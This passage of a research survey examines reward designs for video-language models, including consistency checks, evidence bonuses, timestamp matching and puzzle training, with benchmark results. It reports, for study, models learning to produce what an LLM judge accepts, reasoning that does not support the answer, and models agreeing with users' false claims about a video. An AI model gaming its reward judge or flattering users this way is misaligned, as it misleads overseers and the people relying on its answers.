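| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | −1.36 | −1.29 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | −1.74 | −1.29 |

A correct answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1, so ACRE barely penalises a lucky guess. It has a larger effect in the third row, where the model first answered wrongly but the same reasoning led it to the correct option after the shuffle. ACRE halves the penalty for that response. In practice, it mainly reduces the penalty for sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, which was also the more common mismatch in Huang and colleagues' count.

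The ACRE ablation supports this reading. ACRE scored 65.6% on MMVU, compared with 60.8% for GRPO. Raising the value of 0.9 to 1, which removes the penalty for correct answers that change, gave 64.5%, so most of the gain remained without the penalty. Stronger penalties gave lower scores, with 63.7% at 0.8 and 63.8% at 0.7.

MMVU also accounts for most of ACRE's average gain of 2.2 points on video. The method gained 4.8 points on MMVU, 1.5 on TempCompass and 0.3 on Video-MME. Huang and colleagues compared reward values by their MMVU scores, so the published setting probably benefits from some luck on that benchmark. But all six settings beat GRPO by at least 2.1 points, so the choice of setting cannot explain the whole difference.

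The other measure is how often the model keeps its answer when the options are shuffled. On TempCompass, the rate was 5.9% after supervised training, 10.4% after GRPO and 17.3% after ACRE, all below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Huang and colleagues explain that the reasoning often ends by naming a letter, such as C. After the shuffle, C is a different option, so a model that follows its reasoning and answers C fails the test. A model can therefore score higher just by ending its reasoning with the option's text, such as "she fries eggs", instead of its letter.

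ACRE therefore tests whether the reasoning supports the answer, but not whether the video supports the reasoning. If a model sees only the frying pan and writes that the woman fries eggs, that conclusion leads to the same answer however the options are ordered. The test requires generating only a second final answer, which raised training time by 24% in Huang and colleagues' runs. The reward is based on an answer key rather than a judge's opinions.

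### A bonus for citing what the video shows

Checking the other link requires some record of what the video shows. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Thinking Drifts* because reasoning often made video models worse. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, to reason before answering, its accuracy fell on eight of ten benchmarks. They found that models invented a visual detail early and then reasoned logically from it. If each step has a chance ε of introducing an error, a chain of *T* steps is free of errors with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With a 2% chance per step, 20 steps are all correct only 67% of the time.

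The Visual Evidence Reward uses two models besides the one being trained. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B receives each video with its question and correct answer, and writes down the visual details that support the answer. During training, the text-only model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct checks whether each rollout's reasoning used this evidence. A rollout that passes this check and answers correctly receives an extra reward of 0.3.

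Unlike T-GRPO's, this bonus can differ between correct rollouts for the same question, so GRPO's normalisation does not cancel it. If four of eight rollouts are correct and two of those four cite the evidence, those two get an advantage of +1.24, the other two correct rollouts get +0.73 and the wrong ones get −0.98.

Luo and colleagues gave the evidence writer the correct answer so that it would only have to find support for a known conclusion. However, this also lets it reason backwards from the answer. In one of their published examples, the question is which object a person will pick up next. The evidence describes a shoe on the floor within easy reach and presents picking it up as the natural next step. That step is a prediction that fits the answer rather than something observed in the video. The judge cannot detect such cases because it is not given the video.

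The published gain does not show how much the bonus helped. The trained model, Video-VER, scored on average 4.0 points higher than the untrained model did when it reasoned before answering. The untrained model did better when it answered directly, and the average gain over those scores is 1.7 points. Both gains also include the effects of supervised training, ordinary correctness rewards and a length bonus.

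Video-R1 is a closer comparison, since it had the same starting model and supervised data, though Luo and colleagues added another dataset for reinforcement learning. Video-VER scored 0.3 points higher on average across the six benchmarks for which they used Video-R1's published scores. It had much larger leads on two tests of whether models invent content, VideoHallucer (53.1% against 44.2%) and EventHallusion (70.0% against 51.4%). A bonus for citing evidence could plausibly help on such tests. However, most of the EventHallusion gap comes from Video-R1 scoring below the starting model, which scored 67.3% when it reasoned before answering.

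No ablation removes the bonus. The most informative ablation replaces the evidence with a general caption written without the question or the answer. No benchmark score changed by more than 0.8 points, and the average fell by about 0.4. Luo and colleagues take this drop as support for tailoring evidence to the question. Such a small drop also suggests that any reward for mentioning what is on screen would work nearly as well, or that neither version of the bonus contributed much.

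### Matching claims to moments in the video

Maaz and colleagues ask for more detail. Their Temporal Alignment Reward checks whether the reasoning places events at the right time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reference reasoning with timestamps for each training question, again with the correct answer in hand. During training, a language model extracts every timestamped claim from a rollout, such as "at 0:20 she cracks an egg". A claim matches the reference if it lies within two seconds of a reference claim and the two sentences have similar enough meanings, as measured by a small text-embedding model. Each reference claim can match only once. The reward for a response with *n* claims is

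$$\mathrm{TAR}=g\cdot\frac{\text{number of matched claims}}{n}$$

where *g* is 1 if a language model judges that the reasoning supports the final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward has the same weight as correctness and format.

The score is the share of a response's claims that match the reference, so a response with one safe claim can score 1 while a fuller response with six matches out of ten scores 0.6. Maaz and colleagues accept this because the reference does not list every event, so an event missing from it is not necessarily an error in the response. When they also rewarded covering more of the reference, average accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.8%.

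A wrong answer also earns the full alignment reward if the reasoning agrees with it and every timestamp matches. Its total reward then equals that of a correct answer whose timestamps all miss. The measure of meaning is another weak point, because a small embedding model may well rate sentences about a woman opening a fridge and a woman closing it as similar when they share nearly all their words.

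Maaz and colleagues measure the result with think–answer consistency and a Video Attention Score. For the second measure, a language model reads the reasoning without seeing the video and rates the reasoning's stated reliance on visual details. The score is not based on attention weights inside the model being tested. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Accuracy | Think–answer consistency | Video Attention Score |
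|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 51.9 | – | – |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 47.3 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| Supervised training | 48.9 | 96.8 | 69.7 |
| Then GRPO | 52.3 | 76.8 | 68.0 (published as 61.5) |
| With timestamp matching | 52.7 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| With the consistency condition *g* | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |

The published attention score for GRPO seems to be a mistake. Maaz and colleagues report 75.8 on five general benchmarks and 61.5 on six reasoning benchmarks, which gives an overall average of 68.0. With that correction, timestamp matching raised the score by about 2 points, not 8, and GRPO had barely lowered it. Nearly all of the rise over the untrained model came from supervised training on Gemini's examples, which taught the model to write about timestamps and visible details.

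The full reward raised accuracy by 0.7 points over GRPO. Unlike Luo and colleagues' comparison, this ablation isolates the reward, but the gain is small given that each version appears to have been run only once. Consistency rose more clearly, by 4.8 points. But the same language model judges agreement during training and extracts the conclusions for the consistency measure, so part of that rise could come from the trained model learning to produce what that judge accepts.

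A model's reasoning can agree with its answers more often and sound more visual while its answers become less accurate. In another run, Maaz and colleagues rewarded agreement between reasoning and answer directly, instead of using it as a condition for the timestamp reward. Consistency rose to 98.4% and the attention score rose from 69.4 to 74.5, both better than the published model. But accuracy fell to 49.3%, with losses on all 11 benchmarks. Maaz and colleagues call this an open trade-off between interpretability and performance.

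### Candidate frames without a written record

CF-GRPO, the method in *Reasoning as Intersection*, rewards agreement with frames that probably matter instead of using written evidence. Every sampled frame starts with a small base weight. It gains extra weight if it follows a scene change or if a pretrained image-and-text model rates it as close to the question. The method then divides each frame's weight by the total to get its share, *P(i)*.

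The method then estimates how much the response used each frame. It compares the model's internal representation of every response token with its representation of the frame, averages the similarities, and converts them into shares *u(i)* that add up to 1. The reward for agreement is

$$R_{\mathrm{cf}}=\sum_i P(i)\,u(i)$$

This formula gives a higher reward for using only the frame with the highest *P* than for using all the frames in proportion to *P*. Suppose four frames have values of *P* of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A response that uses them in those proportions earns 0.30, but one that uses only the first frame earns 0.40. This is a problem for questions about the order of events, which usually need more than one frame. The choice of candidate frames can also be a problem. "What does she do after opening the fridge?" mentions the fridge, so the frame closest to the question probably shows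 the fridge, but the answer is in a later frame.

Similarity between the representations of a response and a frame also does not show that the model used that frame. A response that mentions eggs may resemble every frame containing eggs, whether or not any of them led to the answer. *Reasoning as Intersection* describes the candidate frames as a guide, not as true labels. In its ablations, the candidate weights and both steps that sharpen the frame-use scores contributed to performance. In its visual analyses, the trained model's attention was more concentrated on the candidate frames. The reward encourages something close to this, so the result shows that training worked as intended, but not that the candidates were the right frames.

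### What the tests establish, and what judges add

All of these designs could give full credit to a response that reached its answer by a shortcut, though in different ways.

| Design | What earns the extra reward | How a shortcut could still pass | Models involved in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary-R1 | A description from which a text-only reader answers correctly | The wording already gives the answer away | The model's own language part |
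| ACRE | The right option before and after the options move | Reasoning from one revealing frame, stated in words | None beyond the model in training |
| Visual Evidence Reward | A correct answer with reasoning that uses the written evidence | Choosing first, then mentioning visible details | One writes the evidence, another judges |
| Temporal Alignment Reward | Timestamped claims that match a reference, and reasoning that supports the answer | A few safe claims that played no part in the choice | One writes the reference, another extracts claims and judges agreement, and a third compares sentences |
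| CF-GRPO | A response that resembles candidate frames | Mentioning objects in those frames | An image-and-text model ranks frames |

ACRE comes closest to testing whether the reasoning produced the answer, because it holds the reasoning fixed and makes the model choose again. Researchers could test this more directly, and without a judge, by editing the reasoning. If they replaced "she fries eggs" with "she washes the dishes" and the model still chose the eggs, the written reasoning could not have determined the answer. They could also test the evidence without a judge, by removing the frames that the reasoning cites and checking whether the answer changes.

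When a reward depends on a judge, the judge's mistakes reduce the difference in reward between good and bad reasoning. If the judge in the Visual Evidence Reward accepted 90% of the responses that use the evidence and 30% of those that do not, the average bonus would be 0.27 for the first kind and 0.09 for the second. The difference would be 0.18, compared with 0.3 for a perfect judge.

GRPO can also turn a judge's occasional mistake into a large update. If eight rollouts are all correct and all use the evidence, a judge that wrongly rejects each one 10% of the time will reject at least one in 57% of such groups. If it rejects only one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the rollout outside the length range in the earlier example. Random errors should partly average out over many questions, but consistent ones do not. For example, a judge that prefers vivid descriptions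 will train a model to write them.

Luo and colleagues had their judge always choose the most likely next token, which removes random variation but not any consistent preference. Maaz and colleagues checked whether a second judge gave similar attention scores. The correlation averaged 0.71, and 0.65 on their own model's responses. They call the measure stable, but a correlation of 0.65 means one judge's scores account for only about 42% of the variation in the other's. The two judges also belong to the same model family and read the same text without seeing the video, so they could agree on a detail that never appeared on screen.

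## Whether the gains carry over to other videos and tasks

Developers test a model on material absent from its training to check that it has not merely learned to pass the test built into its reward. This material can be new in four ways, and a model that handles one may fail on another.

| What is new | Example | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | Training and testing both shuffle the frames, but of different clips | The model may be reacting to the shuffling |
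| The source of the videos | Training on simulated collisions, testing on home videos | The new questions may allow the same shortcuts |
| The alteration | Training on reversed clips, testing on clips with two events exchanged | The two alterations may be closely related |
| The task | Training on multiple choice, testing on finding when an event happens | The gain may come from something else, such as better formatting |

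Xu's held-out test differed from training only in its questions. Du and colleagues' Event Sequence pairs used an alteration that did not appear in training, though it is similar to reversal.

### From simulated collisions to real videos

Sadhu and Cooper ran the most careful test of transfer between video sources, but they did not test shortcut penalties. They trained models with ordinary rewards for correct answers and with puzzles about frame order.

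| Recipe | Training material | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Questions about CLEVRER's simulated collisions | Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B |
| Puzzles | Unlabelled web videos | The three Qwen models |
| Mixed | Equal parts of both | The three Qwen models |
| Synthetic and real | CLEVRER plus up to 4,000 NExT-QA questions | Qwen3-VL-8B |

In the puzzles, the model restores the order of shuffled groups of frames, decides whether a clip runs backwards, or picks the frame that comes next. For the ordering puzzles, the reward is in effect the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Every run lasted 1,200 updates. Sadhu and Cooper then tested the models on 105 CLEVRER questions, 300 temporal questions from NExT-QA and 306 questions from MVBench. They ran these tests with ordered frames, shuffled frames and no frames.

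| CLEVRER accuracy (%), before → after synthetic training | Ordered | Shuffled | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 → 41.9 | 40.0 → 42.9 | 17.1 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 → 35.2 | 20.0 → 22.9 | 4.8 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 63.8 | 67.6 → 66.7 | 16.2 → 31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6 → 30.5 | 10.5 → 30.5 | 18.1 → 23.8 |

The 8B model's ordered accuracy rose by 4.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −5.6 to 15.1, so it may not have improved at all. Its blind accuracy rose by 10.5 points (0.9 to 20.6), from below the 25% expected from guessing to a level still below the 31.4% that a model would get by always choosing C. Naming no option is a sensible response when there is no video, but it scores zero, so the rise may have come from the model guessing more often after training rather than relying more on wording.

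Much of the improvement in the 4B and Gemma models probably also comes from giving readable answers, as their untrained scores were far below chance even with the video. After puzzle training, the 4B model got 50.5% of the 105 questions right with ordered frames and none right without frames. A model that named an option every time would almost never get all 105 wrong.

Training on synthetic data reduced the 8B model's accuracy on real videos by 26.7 points on NExT-QA (from 70.7% to 44.0%) and 25.2 points on MVBench (from 62.1% to 36.9%). Its accuracy fell on all nine MVBench subtasks. The worst was character order, where it went from about 29 correct answers out of 34 to 4. The 4B model, trained on the same data, gained 2.7 points on NExT-QA and 8.2 on MVBench. Gemma gained 22.2 points on MVBench, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 4.3 on NExT-QA.

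A flaw in the synthetic questions may have contributed to the collapse. Many CLEVRER questions have several correct options, but the program that converted them kept only the last one as the answer. This affected 195 of the original 300 test questions and made D the marked answer for 52% of them. If the training questions were similar, the reward often penalised correct answers and favoured one letter. Unreadable answers may also have contributed, but Sadhu and Cooper have no record of how many there were in these runs. Neither possibility explains why the 4B model did not collapse.

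Adding other training material nearly removed the losses. With puzzles mixed in, the 8B model lost 2.7 points on NExT-QA instead of 26.7. With real questions added, it lost 1.0 point on NExT-QA and 2.3 on MVBench, although NExT-QA was no longer a new source for that model. All the recipes used the same number of updates, so adding material also reduced the number of synthetic questions, which alone could have helped.

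Few of the models, trained or not, scored measurably higher when they saw frames in order rather than shuffled. In 38 of 41 combinations of model and test set, the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions, and one of the three here was an untrained model. The clearest exception was the 4B model after synthetic training, which scored 12.4 points higher on CLEVRER with ordered frames. The intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so these tests could easily miss an advantage of 3 or 4 points.

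The 8B model's collapse is a reason to test any new reward on videos from other sources. It does not predict how rewards that penalise shortcuts will perform, because their developers have mostly trained models on varied collections of real videos.

### Whether supervised training transfers better

Sadhu and Cooper also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answer. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, the same pool of questions with exactly one correct option, and three random seeds for each method. On new CLEVRER questions, the untrained model scored 60.7%, GRPO 67.4% and supervised training 71.3%. Every response was readable, and the interval for the 3.9-point difference between GRPO and supervised training excludes zero. GRPO's order advantage was 2.8 points smaller, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

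On real videos, how GRPO compares with supervised training depends on whether unreadable answers are counted. This was true of NExT-QA and also of MVBench, where GRPO scored 4.1 points lower overall but only 0.58 points lower on the questions that both methods answered readably. With unreadable answers left out, the intervals for the difference between the methods included zero on both sets. About 10% of GRPO's NExT-QA responses and 5% of its MVBench responses were unreadable, compared with almost none after supervised training. Leaving them out may make GRPO look better than it is if the questions it failed to answer readably were harder than average. The overall score is more relevant to anyone who needs a working system, but both scores help in judging what the model learned about video.

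The three seeds also show how much training runs vary. The standard deviation of the difference between the methods was 0.8 points for CLEVRER accuracy and 1.6 for the change in order advantage. Most comparisons of shortcut rewards use a single run, and many of their gains are between 1 and 3 points. The variation may be larger or smaller with other models and data, but a 1-point gain from one run is weak evidence. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, reordering the options alone also moved some benchmark scores by more than 1 point.

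### Outside tests of Video-R1

In *ViSS-R1*, Fang, Song and colleagues argue that models such as Video-R1 use only a few cues from a video. In a test described in the supplement, they masked a random share of the frames and measured how far accuracy fell. Video-R1's accuracy fell only slightly, especially on VSI-Bench and MMVU, and its MMVU score rose when 40% of the frames were masked. Their own model, ViSS-R1, lost more accuracy, which they interpret as a sign that it uses more of the video.

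Random masking cannot separate a model that follows events from one that takes a shortcut, because neighbouring frames show much the same thing. Masking 40% of 32 frames leaves 19. If the frying pan in the cooking clip is visible in six of the 32, the chance of hiding all six is below 1%, so a model can still use the pan as a shortcut. The remaining frames will usually also show the woman opening the fridge, taking out eggs and frying them, so a model that follows events can still do so. The test also compares Video-R1 only with a rival system. Without results for Qwen2.5-VL, from which both models started, we cannot tell whether Video-R1's order bonus made it more or less sensitive to missing frames.

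In a second test, Fang and colleagues treat sensitivity as a weakness. They rotated, reversed or shuffled the videos and asked each model to identify the alteration as well as answer the question. Video-R1 lost 3.2 points on VSI-Bench and 3.4 on Video-MME, while ViSS-R1 lost 2.5 and 1.2. Fang and colleagues describe the smaller losses as robustness. The two interpretations of sensitivity can be reconciled, since masking removes information and rotation does not. But ViSS-R1's training had included these alterations and questions about them. A model that ignored frame order would also be robust to shuffling.

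Video-R1 did worse than its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on HallusionBench, which tests image-and-text models for invented content and visual illusions. Its overall accuracy was 58.8%, down from 61.8%, and it lost 2.1 and 2.8 points on two stricter measures. ViSS-R1 scored 61.4% overall but improved on both stricter measures. A reward for frame order doesn't directly help with still images, so the lack of improvement is unsurprising. The decline could come from Video-R1's supervised stage, reinforcement learning or the order bonus, and the test does not separate their effects.

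### Practising on puzzles with an answer key

Three groups have trained models on puzzles that a program can make from any video. The correct answer follows from what the program did to the video, so the program can mark a model's answer exactly. This avoids a weakness of CRPO, which accepts any changed answer to a dynamic question.

| | Puzzle | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| ViSS-R1 | Name the alteration: rotated, reversed, two clips exchanged, or an image flipped or cut up | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
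| VideoSSR | Find an altered segment, count shapes added to frames, or restore the order of clips | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| MVP | Choose the frames missing from a gap and put them in order | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |

All three improve scores on ordinary questions, which is transfer to a different task, but it is harder to find out why. In training, ViSS-R1 shows the model an altered video and asks it both to name the alteration, for a reward of 0.5, and to answer an ordinary question, for a reward of up to 1. At test time, the model sees unaltered videos and gets only the ordinary question.

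| Accuracy (%) | Average of six benchmarks | TempCompass | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 54.6 | 70.6 | 54.7 |
| Then reward for the puzzle only | 56.3 | 74.3 | 56.0 |
| Then reward for the answer only | 57.7 | 73.9 | 58.0 |
| Both rewards | 59.4 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| Both rewards, still images only | 57.7 | 75.0 | 57.8 |
| Both rewards, videos only | 58.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

The puzzle reward adds 1.7 points on average to a model already rewarded for correct answers, close to the 1.9 points from the order bonus in Video-R1. Fang and colleagues found that a puzzle reward of 0.5 worked best on these same six benchmarks, so some of the gain is probably luck.

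The model trained only on still images, using puzzles about rotated, flipped and rearranged pictures, scored 75.0% on TempCompass, a benchmark meant to test the understanding of time. That was within 0.3 points of the full model, so most of the improvement on TempCompass evidently did not require training on frame order.

A higher score could come from GRPO itself. Fang and colleagues point out that altered videos made the questions harder, so fewer groups of rollouts were entirely correct and more groups contributed to training. The puzzle reward can also provide a training signal when every ordinary answer in a group is correct, as Visionary-R1's description bonus can. More rollouts per question or harder ordinary questions might have a similar effect without requiring the model to examine the video more closely.

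### Where puzzle training helps most

He, Qu and colleagues, in *VideoSSR*, tested their model on a wider range of tasks. They gave partial credit because exact answers were too rare. The untrained model restored the order of six clips correctly only 1.3% of the time, so under an all-or-nothing reward about 90% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no correct answer and teach the model nothing. Their reward for this puzzle is

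$$R=1-\frac{E}{E_{\max}}$$

where *E* adds up how many places each clip is from its correct position and $E_{\max}$ is the value for a fully reversed sequence. With six clips $E_{\max}$ is 18, so exchanging two neighbouring clips (*E* = 2) still earns 0.89.

VideoSSR gained 5.1 points on average over 17 benchmarks when given up to 48 frames. Its score rose from 19.5 to 51.9 on one of them, a set of puzzles that He and colleagues built themselves. On the other 16, the average gain is 3.4 points and the median is 1.5.

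| Type of task | Gain in points, at up to 48 frames |
|---|---|
| General questions | MVBench 1.2, TempCompass 1.0, AoTBench 1.5, Vinoground 10.6 |
| Long videos | Video-MME 0.7, LVBench 1.4, LongVideoBench 1.1, CGBench 0.8 |
| Finding when something happens | QVHighlights 14.7, ActivityNet 4.6, CharadesSTA 1.1, TACoS 1.8 |
| Complex reasoning | VideoMMMU 1.5, Video-TT 1.9, VCRBench 7.9, CVBench 2.3 |

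Two of the three largest gains are on tasks that resemble the training puzzles. Finding the moment that matches a description is similar to finding an altered segment, and VCRBench involves putting clips in order. Vinoground, where the model matches videos with captions that differ in the order of events, is less like the puzzles, so its gain is the best evidence here of a broader improvement in temporal understanding. But the score on AoTBench, Xue and colleagues' arrow-of-time benchmark, which also tests temporal order, rose by only 1.5 points.

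He and colleagues also trained models on one puzzle at a time and tested them with up to 32 frames.

| Training | Video-MME | CharadesSTA (finding moments) | VCRBench (ordering clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 50.3 | 7.4 |
| Finding altered segments | 64.8 | 53.8 | 4.1 |
| Counting shapes | 64.9 | 51.4 | 5.5 |
| Ordering clips | 64.8 | 51.0 | 15.9 |
| All three | 65.2 | 52.1 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary questions (ReWatch, 27,000) | 64.7 | 51.6 | 2.7 |

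Each puzzle about time helped most with the task it resembles. Training on finding altered segments or on counting lowered the score for ordering clips. On Video-MME, the three puzzles gave almost identical gains, even though counting circles and triangles pasted onto frames has nothing to do with following events. Training on a similar number of ordinary questions did nearly as well as the puzzles on Video-MME and CharadesSTA, and the puzzles had a clear advantage only in ordering clips.

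He and colleagues compared 14 ways of altering a segment and found that changes to its timing were the least useful. Models trained on slowed, sped-up, stuttering or shuffled segments scored between 63.4% and 63.9% on Video-MME, slightly below the untrained model's 64.1%. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-VL relies on written timestamps to track time and that images contradicting those timestamps confuse it. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that training on shuffled frames improves general video understanding. The final training set used swapped colours, rotation, zooming out and mirroring instead.

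That choice makes shuffling a new alteration for the segment-finding puzzle. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true intervals. For shuffled segments it rose from 14.1 to 41.0, where random guessing would give about 25. For the four practised alterations it reached between 67.8 and 94.4, so the skill partly carried over, perhaps with help from the separate clip-ordering puzzle. VideoJigsaw-7B, which was trained only to put clips in order, scored 2.1 on finding altered segments in general, compared with 8.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both scores are below chance, so the difference may reflect trouble giving times in the required form.

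### Filling a gap in a video

In *MVP*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to reconstruct a missing part of a video. A program takes 15 distinct frames, removes two to four and mixes them with other frames from the same video to make six candidates. For *K* missing frames, each correct frame earns 3/*K* in the correct place and 0.9/*K* in the wrong place. Each frame in a run that keeps the right relative order but starts in the wrong place earns a further 0.9/*K*. If the missing frames are A, B and C, the answer "A, B, C" earns 3.0, while "B, C, A" earns 1.5, made up of 0.9 for the frames and 0.6 for keeping B before C.

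| Accuracy (%) with 64 frames | LongVideoBench | LVBench | MLVU | TempCompass | Average of all six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 48.0 | 32.9 | 57.1 | 66.0 | 49.6 |
| Trained to order clips | 53.2 | 36.1 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 53.0 |
| MVP, exact matches only | 53.5 | 37.0 | 60.5 | 67.1 | 52.1 |
| MVP | 55.9 | 38.2 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 53.7 |

The largest gains are on benchmarks that include long videos, so puzzles made from 15 frames seem to help with long videos too. InternVL3.5-8B gained a similar 3.9 points on average, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gained 1.7. Sun and colleagues conclude that filling gaps teaches finer temporal relationships than ordering clips does. The TempCompass results do not support this, because the clip-ordering model, which had twice as much training data, scored half a point higher.

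This comparison doesn't include a model trained with GRPO on ordinary questions. The starting scores are also low. Sun and colleagues measured 66.0% for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, while Fang and colleagues reported 72.6%, more than MVP reached after training. Different test settings could explain the gap, but they also mean that MVP could have gained by learning to reason and answer in the expected format. Sun and colleagues repeated their experiments three to five times and got identical scores because they fixed the random seeds, so the repeats don't show how much a fresh training run would differ.

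### Shortcuts that frame order does not reveal

A model could use frame order perfectly and still ignore the video in other situations. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark for finding such failures. It tests 11 general-purpose models, none of which is a published model trained with the anti-shortcut rewards described here, so the results show which problems remain but not how much those rewards would help.

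| Score (%) | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a false claim by the user | 89.6 | 78.9 | 38.6 |
| Answering correctly after actions change places | 94.9 | 69.1 | 16.0 |
| Recognising that a video is blank | 100.0 | 8.5 | 14.9 |
| Spotting spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object | 93.0 | 91.3 | 56.2 |
| Spotting temporal anomalies, such as shuffled frames | 97.0 | 30.6 | 2.8 |

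In the test of false claims, the user claims to be a video expert, describes something that did not happen and asks whether it is true. If the user says the woman in the cooking clip washed the dishes, a model that agrees with everyone will say yes whether the frames are ordered or shuffled. Comparing the ordered and shuffled versions during training would not correct this habit unless the training questions contained false claims. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make the habit worse. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of false claims before that stage and 29.1% after.

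In the tests with blank videos, the prompt contains a recipe and a question such as which action came last. Every frame is black, so the model should say that there is nothing to see, but most models answered from the recipe. With this kind of leading prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's predictions were almost the same for a real video as for a blank one. The KL divergence between them was 0.48, compared with 4.27 for a neutral prompt. T-GRPO and ArrowRL reward answers that match an answer key, so neither directly teaches a model to decline, though CRPO's "None of the above" option comes closer.

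The test that swaps the actions is the closest to what order rewards target. The video might show food being served before it is cooked, while the wording still suggests the usual order. Across this test and the two with blank or unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of the models' errors matched the most plausible answer from the text. The swapped-action test would be a good one for a model trained with CRPO, because each segment still runs forwards and the wording favours the wrong answer.

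Whether any reward can repair a failure may depend on where the model loses the information. Sethuraman and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as linear probes, on the internal activations of Qwen-VL models. A probe could tell forward from reversed videos with 73.1% accuracy using the vision encoder's output, but accuracy fell to between 51% and 53% in the language model's late layers, close to the 50% expected by chance. They conclude that expectations about how events usually unfold override the evidence. But late layers may mainly prepare the next word, which would make the video's direction hard to read from them even if it had influenced the answer.

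For camera movement, such as panning or zooming, the probe reached only 39.3% accuracy at the vision encoder, where chance is 25%, and no later layer did better. Models identified the movement 10% to 20% of the time, compared with 98% for people. In image models, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* found that freezing the middle or late layers removed most of the gains from reinforcement learning, while freezing the early layers removed much less. A reward that mostly changes the later layers might help a model act on the direction of time, but it could do little about camera movement, which the encoder barely captures.

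A further test splits each frame into four partial views, shown one after another with the rest blacked out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on temporal questions fell from 74% to 8%, although people could still answer more than 92% of the questions they had got right with full frames. Order rewards do not train models to combine partial views, since each shuffled frame still shows the whole scene.

### Newer and larger models

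The newest closed models in these studies date from 2025. GPT-5 put six clips back in order in 39.0% of He and colleagues' puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 25.3%, and the much smaller VideoSSR-8B in 24.3% after training. Among newer open models, Qwen3.8-27B scored 36.5 in *InfiniteWorld* from text alone, 41.4 with shuffled frames and 43.2 with ordered frames. Ordering the frames raised its score by 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a newer and larger model does not necessarily depend more on frame order.

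These scores cannot show whether shortcut rewards work at larger scale, because the tests of closed models do not report which rewards the developers used. The published experiments with T-GRPO, ArrowRL, TGPO and CRPO used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.
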